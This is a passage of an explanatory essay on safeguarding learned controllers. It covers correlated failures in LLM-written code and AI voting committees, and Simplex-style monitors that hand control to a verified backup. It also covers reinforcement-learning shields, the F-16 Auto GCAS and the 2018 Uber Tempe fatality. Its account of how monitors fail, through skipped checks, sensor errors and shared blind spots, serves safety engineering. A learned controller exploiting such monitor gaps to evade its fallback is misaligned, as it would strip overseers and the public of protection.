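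When AI models write the programs, the choice of model has the most effect on whether they fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and mixing models raised this share to 44%. Mixing programming languages raised it from 37% to 44%, while varying the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.

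The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than expected by chance rose from 66% on ordinary inputs to 72% on edge cases. This is a problem for backups, because controllers tend to need them in unusual situations.

### What redundancy still buys

Using several versions can still be worthwhile when their failures are correlated. Across Knight and Leveson's programs, voting in groups of three cut the average failure rate 17-fold, from 700 per million to 40 per million. With independent failures, it would have fallen to one or two per million. In NASA's experiment, voting cut the rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. Voting works well against errors that only one version makes, and these can account for much of the failure rate when the versions are otherwise good.

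The gains level off as the number of versions grows. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, showed mathematically that shared errors keep the error rate of a majority vote above a minimum, however many members vote. They also analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Using correlations measured on half of the questions, they predicted the losses from voting on the other half more accurately than a model that assumed independence did. A designer can do the same before paying for a fourth or fifth version, at least for common errors. For very rare failures, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

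*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) also cites correlated faults in learned components as the reason to combine different algorithms or sensors. The Simplex architecture takes this approach further with a simple, verifiable controller.

Disagreement between versions is useful even when nobody knows which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that relied on it. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much for too long, because the crew could fly and land without it. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed.

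Such a comparison detects nearly every failure of a single version, but it misses cases in which both versions give the same wrong answer. For the first set of models in Kim and colleagues' study, it would miss 60% of the joint errors. It also causes false activations. When two equally reliable versions disagree because one is wrong, the main controller is right about half the time, but the train stops anyway.

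## The Simplex architecture: a simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture gives two controllers unequal roles, which avoids having to decide which one is right when they disagree. An advanced controller runs the system most of the time, and a much simpler one, which engineers have verified, serves as the backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a situation the simple controller can't handle.

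Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and several colleagues originally developed the design for software upgrades. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, used it to install new control software while a system was running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha's group later let outsiders upload their own software over the web to control a real pendulum. If the software had bugs, the system took back control before the pendulum fell. A learned controller poses much the same problem as the uploaded software, because nobody has been able to verify it.

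Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved always sorts correctly, and a fast one that they can't verify. The system runs the fast program first, with a time limit, and lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. If the fast program finishes in time, the system checks in a single pass whether the list is in order, and uses it if it is. Otherwise the slow program sorts the items, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

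A steering command is harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha therefore proposes checking only whether the system would still be in a controllable state after carrying out the command. The system rejects any command that might fail this check and gives all others "the benefit of doubt".

Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and that airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the older rules could keep it stable.

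### The switching condition

The state of a system is the information needed to predict what it will do next, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region, R, as the largest set of safe states from which the simple controller's action always leads to another state in the set.

Let s be the present state, a the command that the advanced controller proposes, and f(s, a) the state that would follow. The monitor applies this rule at every step:

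switch to the simple controller if f(s, a) could lie outside R

If the system starts inside R, it never leaves. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the advanced command leads to another state in R, or the simple controller acts, which also leads to a state in R. This holds for any advanced controller, even a badly trained network, provided that the monitor predicts the next state correctly, the simple controller runs on time, and faults in the advanced software can't corrupt either of them.

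The monitor can predict the next state by simulating one step. If the outcome is uncertain, it can compute every state that might follow. It can also ignore the proposed command and assume the worst possible command, which is simpler but makes it switch to the backup controller earlier.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b), which here is 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves the car enough room to stop.

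The monitor can't wait until the obstacle is 40 metres away, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² in between. It has to plan for that:

- distance covered before the next check: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres
- speed at the next check: 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
- stopping distance from that speed: 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 metres
- total: 42.81 metres

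If the obstacle is 43 metres away, the learned controller can safely keep control for another tenth of a second. At 42.7 metres, the monitor must switch to the simple controller. A monitor that used the plain stopping distance might let the car continue at 40.1 metres. If the car then accelerated, it would start braking 2 metres too late and hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

More frequent checks reduce the margin. With one check per second, the same car would have to start braking 69 metres away. The margin can also be smaller if the monitor has access to the learned controller's proposed command. If that command is only to hold the car's speed, the monitor can wait until 42 metres.

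### Weaker brakes and faulty sensors

The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. The table shows what could happen if the monitor keeps using 42.8 metres when one of its assumptions is wrong.

| What is wrong | Distance at which the car should switch | Worst impact speed if it switches at 42.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.8 m | No impact |
| Brakes achieve 4 m/s² | 53.0 m | 33 km/h |
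| Brakes achieve 3 m/s² | 70.0 m | 46 km/h |
| Sensor overstates the distance by 2 m | 44.8 m | 16 km/h |
| Sensor reading is 0.2 s old | 46.8 m | 23 km/h |

Small errors matter because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. In a perfect stop at 5 m/s², the car is still doing 16 km/h with 2 metres to go. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may no longer work if a physical failure changes how the system moves. Their version is meant to cope with software faults and physical failures at the same time.

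A designer can instead assume weak brakes from the start. A monitor set for 4 m/s² switches at 53 metres, which is safe on a damp road. On a dry road this causes false activations, because the learned controller still has 10 metres in which to act. A cautious estimate of the recoverable region also causes false activations, and exact regions are hard to compute for complicated machines. *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* describes a method that does part of the calculation while the system runs. On a pendulum balancing upright, the method made the usable region 227% larger than an earlier method did, so the advanced controller could keep control in many more states.

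The car example also assumes that stopping is the right response, but stopping may be wrong if a lorry is close behind. A fallback can cause an injury if it acts on an incorrect assessment of the situation, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

### Neural Simplex: retraining the learned controller

In the original design, once the simple controller took over, the advanced controller stayed off until someone turned it on again. A robot that the simple controller has stopped is safe but doesn't finish its job, and if the learned controller resumes unchanged, it will probably make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues' version, Neural Simplex, retrains the learned controller while the simple one is in control and then switches back to it.

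The researchers tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers allow another centimetre for what its sensors might miss. The monitor therefore switches to the simple controller if a command would bring the rover, at full speed, within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It hands control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Without the gap between these two distances, control could pass back and forth many times a second.

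While the simple controller drives the rover, the learned controller keeps generating commands that the rover doesn't carry out. The software simulates what each command would have done and uses the result for reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones. The penalty for a command that would have triggered a switch is 20,000 points, and the reward for reaching the target is 10,000.

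The simple controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the software about 71,000 chances to update the learned controller. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned controller without its backup, from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. Runs with an unsafe command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The rover still needed its backup because of the eight unsafe runs that remained. Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less than retraining on the situations the rover had met. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may not carry over to a new course.

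Each update to the learned controller while it is in use creates a version that nobody has tested. This doesn't weaken the safety argument, because the argument never relied on the learned controller.

The second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin to a person with diabetes. The simple controller turns the pump off but can't remove insulin already delivered, so the monitor has to simulate the later effects of each dose before allowing it. Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training early to get a poor controller. It gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained controller did so in none. The software needed only 61 updates, and the simple controller never had to take over after the first 400 of 10,000 simulated runs. Starting from such a poor controller makes the improvement look larger than it would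 for one that a company might sell.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner normally makes mistakes during training, which is a problem if it trains on a real machine. A shield is software that checks each action the learner chooses and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the machine. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to construct a shield automatically from a formal safety rule and a model of the system. Their method works for systems with a finite number of states and actions, so designers must first reduce a continuous system, such as a moving car, to a finite model. A shield usually corrects one action at a time and leaves the learner in charge, whereas Simplex switches to another controller until it is safe to switch back.

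If a shield replaces a learner's unsafe actions during training, the learner may not learn to avoid them. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms. In one version, a safe action replaced each unsafe one and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner received a penalty for its own unsafe action, and the simulation then ended the attempt safely. In 1,000 test runs each, the controllers trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command every time, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps, while the penalised controllers never did.

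The likely reason is that the first group was never penalised for a bad choice, because something else always corrected it. The test put shielding at a disadvantage because it ended each run at the first unsafe command, whereas a shield would have replaced the command and let the run continue. Still, the result is a good reason to penalise unsafe choices as well as correct them, and not to remove a shield just because training has finished.

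*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares Simplex with two other ways of correcting commands. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe, but near the edge of the safe region it can turn on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. Blending mixes the commands of both controllers and gives the simple one more weight as danger increases. The two commands can cancel each other out, so if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the blended command may steer straight into it.

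### Black-Box Simplex: checking plans during operation

Verifying even a simple controller can be difficult. Braking in a straight line is easy to analyse, but a rule for keeping 15 aircraft apart is not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with checks during operation. Their system repeats four steps:

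1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller turns it into a complete plan that begins with this command and should end in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and the system carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

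The system needs one safe plan at the start, such as having every aircraft fly in its own circle. After that, it always has a plan that the monitor has checked, so both controllers can be wrong without causing an accident. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would never let the advanced controller act. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the advanced controller stays in control the whole time if it never proposes an unrecoverable command and if the backup controller and the monitor find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

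In the main experiment, simulated F-16s started around a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup controller was a set of neural networks approximating a collision-avoidance system for drones. That system originally used a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes, and most analysis of it had covered only two aircraft at a time. The results table shows the closest distance between any two aircraft when the networks worked alone and when Black-Box Simplex checked the plans. The monitor required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart.

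| Number of aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent all of them on a long detour. Black-Box Simplex intervened less and let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes, so the checks reduced needless interventions as well as dangerous ones. In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle at the same time. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot reached its target without a collision.

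These results depend on an accurate model of how the aircraft move. In the 15-aircraft test, the separation exceeded the requirement by 15 centimetres, which is less than any real position sensor could guarantee at that speed. The monitor can allow for errors by computing every position each vehicle might reach. This computation took about two milliseconds for seven robots, but a group of aircraft is much harder to analyse.

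Computing time is also a constraint, because the system chooses a new command every two seconds. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, but simulating 15 of them one after another would be less than four times faster. If a check took too long, the aircraft would follow their stored plan, so they wouldn't crash, but they might not reach their destinations.

### Trials on real machines

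Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the design into two physical systems. They divided one computer into two isolated parts and ran the neural network in one and the monitor and simple controller in the other, so that a crash or cyberattack in the neural network's part couldn't stop the monitor or the simple controller.

The first system was a pendulum balancing upright on a rotating arm. An evolutionary algorithm trained the network that controlled it, with 50 candidates over 250 generations. The monitor calculated an instability score, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller is sure to recover. It switched to the simple controller when the score reached 1 and back to the network when the score fell to 0.1. After a hard push, the network drove the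 pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and then switched back to the network.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge leaving out part of the switching condition. Their monitor checked whether the pendulum had already left the region, but not whether the next command would take it out. This is the same shortcut as using 40 metres instead of 42.8 in the car example. They explain that computing time was short, that their estimate of the region was cautious, and that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. The system had to produce a command every 4 milliseconds, and the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds to respond. Leaving out the check is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it means the system had a good test record and not a proof.

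The second system was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about two metres wide and measured distances with laser pulses (lidar). As the rover approached an obstacle, the simple controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the simple controller limited the speed near the walls and the rover finished the course.

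The designers made the safety zones at the sides smaller than those in front because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the narrow corridor. They argue that this is safe because the network's speed is normally limited to 1 m/s. That argument doesn't apply to the simulated attack, which raised the limit to 2 m/s, and one successful run is weak evidence that the smaller zones are large enough at that speed.

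Jäger and colleagues gave a mobile robot several simple controllers to choose from. They worked out each one's recoverable region in advance, so the monitor only had to look up which regions applied to the current conditions. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available. The system kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults, and it worked with a learned controller that imitated recorded driving.

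### When the car doesn't see the obstacle

Bansal and colleagues, including Sha, give the monitor its own obstacle detector to keep it from sharing the main controller's blind spots. The detector uses lidar and a geometric method simple enough to analyse mathematically. It is certain to detect any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be to guarantee detection. This limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

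The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator. They imitated the learned driving software missing an obstacle by recording its commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in place. The car hit an obstacle in its own lane in all ten runs without the safety layer, and stopped every time when the layer was active.

The needless stops came in a second test, with the obstacle in the next lane. The car always drove past safely without the safety layer, but the basic layer braked it to a halt in nine of ten runs. The researchers then let the layer use the learned software's estimate of lane positions, so that it eased off the accelerator instead of braking for an obstacle in the next lane. The car then finished seven of ten runs, taking about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without the safety layer.

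Using learned software inside a safety layer breaks a common rule of safety engineering. Bansal and colleagues justify doing so by showing that a failure of obstacle detection alone can't cause a collision, as long as lane detection works independently of it. If both fail at once, the new version is riskier than the basic one. They also assume that the sensors and brakes work. Their further assumption that obstacles don't move excludes most of what happens on a city street, including a pedestrian stepping into the road.

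*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes placing a Simplex layer around machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and advises against letting those models control the machine directly. The monitor still needs a definition of the safe states, which is fairly easy to write for a braking car but much harder for a household robot that has to follow spoken instructions.

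### The F-16 system that overrides its pilot

F-16 fighters already use a similar system. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when the plane is about to hit the ground. It overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller, but Sha's argument applies to both because it includes human operators among the complex components that nobody can verify.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that a fighter pilot can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness under high acceleration, becoming disoriented or concentrating too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Weber writes for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin and NASA.

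The system compares the aircraft's speed and heading with stored terrain data. According to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), it first alerts the pilot, then automatically turns the aircraft and pulls it up if the pilot doesn't respond.

A simplified calculation shows how late such a system can act. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s, takes half a second to roll upright, and then pulls up along a circular path with an acceleration of 40 m/s². The path has a radius of 200² / 40 = 1,000 metres. The aircraft loses about 71 metres of height during the roll and 293 metres during the pull-up, so the manoeuvre has to begin at least 364 metres above flat ground. A pilot who took two seconds to react would need a warning 283 metres higher. An automatic system can act later, so it interferes less often with pilots who are flying low on purpose.

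That matters because fighter pilots often fly low, and an unexpected pull-up in combat could be dangerous. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, states the limit on false activations as a principle rather than a number: the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". A conscious pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

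The 416th Flight Test Squadron tested the system in flight at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Edwards Air Force Base reports that a foreign trainee later lost consciousness during a flight from Arizona. The system pulled the aircraft up, and the trainee survived.

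By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. A Lockheed Martin executive gave these figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The count comes from the manufacturer, but each case involves a real aircraft and pilot, which makes it more persuasive than a simulation. It doesn't include missed activations or needless pull-ups, so it can't show how reliable the system is overall. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. Combined with Weber's figure, that would be almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

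Auto GCAS can also fail together with the aircraft it protects, because it takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't act if that computer has failed. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 that didn't yet have the system disappeared off the island's east coast, and the air force said a computer failure could have been the cause. Lawmakers pressed for faster installation, but Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against blaming the crash on the missing system.

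## Uber, 2018: automatic braking switched off and a human left as the backup

Unlike Auto GCAS, which takes over when a pilot fails to act, Uber's test cars in Arizona relied on a person to take over when the software failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. It drove itself along mapped routes at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), with an employee, the vehicle operator, in the driver's seat. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times.

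The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency notes that developers of automated driving systems rely on machine learning. But much of what went wrong in Tempe came from rules that Uber's engineers chose.

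### The last six seconds

The car's own records give the following sequence. "Unknown" means that the software had detected an object but could not tell what it was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown | Not moving | Lidar detects her as a new object |
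| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Not moving | |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above | |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Not moving | |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
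| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before then, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

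The sensors picked up Herzberg early enough, but the software never detected that she was crossing the road. Predicting a path requires at least two positions, and the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg from "vehicle" to "unknown" or "bicycle", it treated her as a new, stationary object. A person walking at a typical 1.4 m/s covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, about two lane widths, so her full track would have shown where she was going.

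When a classification did last for a moment, another rule caused a different error. The software assigned each type of object a likely goal and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

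### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert them when it began.

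If the operator had not acted by the end of the second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

These rules worked against each other. A second without braking makes a collision with a stationary obstacle straight ahead harder to avoid. If the situation already exceeded the software's limits, it would exceed them further after that second, so the car would never brake hard unless the hazard eased or another path opened.

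The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the limits' effect. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², and police tests found that the car could average 9 m/s² on that road. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and stopping took about 40 metres. Even without the one-second wait, braking within those limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 63 km/h to a little over 50 km/h.

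In UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, an engineer estimates that braking throughout the last 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car to 24 mph (39 km/h), which would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. The estimate assumes that the brakes reach full strength instantly.

Uber suppressed braking to avoid false activations. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the company said it did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". In the final report, Uber's stated concern is that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

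That concern was legitimate. US regulators have been investigating automatic brakes on Daimler trucks that may stop for misidentified objects. By October 2025 they had reviewed 347 reports and linked false activations to 24 crashes, 13 injuries and one death, according to The Brake Report (2025). Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking, but the record gave Uber reason to worry about stopping abruptly in traffic.

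Uber relied on the operator to handle the missed activations that suppression would cause. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that withheld braking when a crash was unavoidable, because the combination removed protection when other safeguards had already failed.

### The Volvo's own brakes

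The XC90 left the factory with a safety system called City Safety, which warned the driver of a likely collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists using its own radar and camera. It worked when a person drove the car but shut off whenever Uber's software took control.

Uber and Volvo both considered Uber's driving system and Volvo's City Safety incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to choose between the commands if both systems tried to brake. Leaving City Safety on would not have been safe, because a backup that interferes with the main controller's sensors can cause the failures it is supposed to catch.

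Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe. Nobody knew Herzberg's exact movements, so Volvo's engineers tried 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the time of the actual crash and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even when the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

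City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from braking hard straight away.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which City Safety could respond to pedestrians. But independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gave Volvo's result some support. When Thatcham repeated the scenario on a closed course, the same model of car either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

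The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy by turning off Volvo's systems without replacing everything they could do. Uber's software had its own emergency braking, but in some respects it performed worse than the system it replaced. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had resolved the technical obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

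### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. A new tablet had made note-taking simpler, and with one person per car the company could run more cars.

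The second employee had mainly been there to take notes, so nobody can be sure they would have noticed Herzberg in time. But they might have, and the operator would have found it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB found that removing the second employee took away another layer of redundancy and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet.

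Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and it banned phone use. The operator in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its records show that she did not use it then.

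A camera recorded all this, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. This is not certain, because drivers in the takeover studies mentioned earlier needed almost three seconds on average to take over, and Uber's software issued no takeover request until 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

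Each of Uber's decisions was easier to defend if the operator was watching the road, and together they made the outcome depend almost entirely on whether she was watching.

### Why people monitor reliable automation poorly

Someone who supervises a reliable machine can watch for hours without needing to intervene, and comes to expect that the next hour will be the same. Researchers call the resulting lapse in monitoring "automation complacency."

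*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) measured it with a computer flight simulation. Twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel supply, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The software missed some of the sixteen faults in each ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to notice and correct each one it missed. The researchers had told them that the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

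In one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of the group, and nine of the 16 for the other half. In a second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels. After the fourth block, the second group noticed more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while the first group's detection rate stayed low. The researchers then shut the software off for the last 20 minutes. The first group improved, but still detected fewer faults than the second.

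People whose software missed seven faults per block were no more alert than those whose software missed two. Constant performance seems to have been enough to make people stop checking, even when the software was plainly unreliable. Both versions failed far more often than a car fit for public roads would, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when failures are very rare. The NTSB cites other research in which people were worse at detecting failures when the automation seldom failed.

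A later version with 40 participants also showed that competing tasks matter. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that constant reliability led to much worse detection of failures after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently. This suggests that adding note-taking to the job of the person watching the road was a mistake. The television show was another competing task, which Vasquez chose herself.

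Attention can also fade without distraction. *Underload on the Road* reviews research on watching for rare events, where most of the decline in attention comes in the first 15 minutes. Uber's software had been driving for 19 minutes without interruption when the car hit Herzberg. But in the simulator study *Mind the road*, neither the time spent driving nor the use of automation had a significant overall effect on how quickly people responded to hazards, although responses slowed slightly over time when the car was partly automated.

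Keeping people's eyes on the road is only a partial remedy. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object. They apparently saw it but expected the car to deal with it.

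A human backup therefore tends to get weaker as the main controller gets better. In a hypothetical case, if the software makes 100 dangerous failures and the operator catches 90% of them, ten go uncaught. If the software improves to 20 failures but the operator now catches only half, ten still go uncaught, and the company has gained no safety from the better software.

### What followed for Uber, the operator and the family

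Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test a week later. In May the company closed its Arizona programme, and about 300 people lost their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) and with two employees in each car. A new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

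City Safety now stayed on, and Uber had removed the one-second suppression. Uber's software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, which is encouraging, but it was testing on a slow one-mile loop, which is much easier than a 45 mph road.

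The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended further investigation of Vasquez. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation, according to ABC15.

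*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that anyone assigning blame should consider how much prolonged supervision reduces a driver's ability to respond. The argument applies only partly to Vasquez, because she broke a clear rule by watching a show. But Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly, and it had the means to check how she was doing it.

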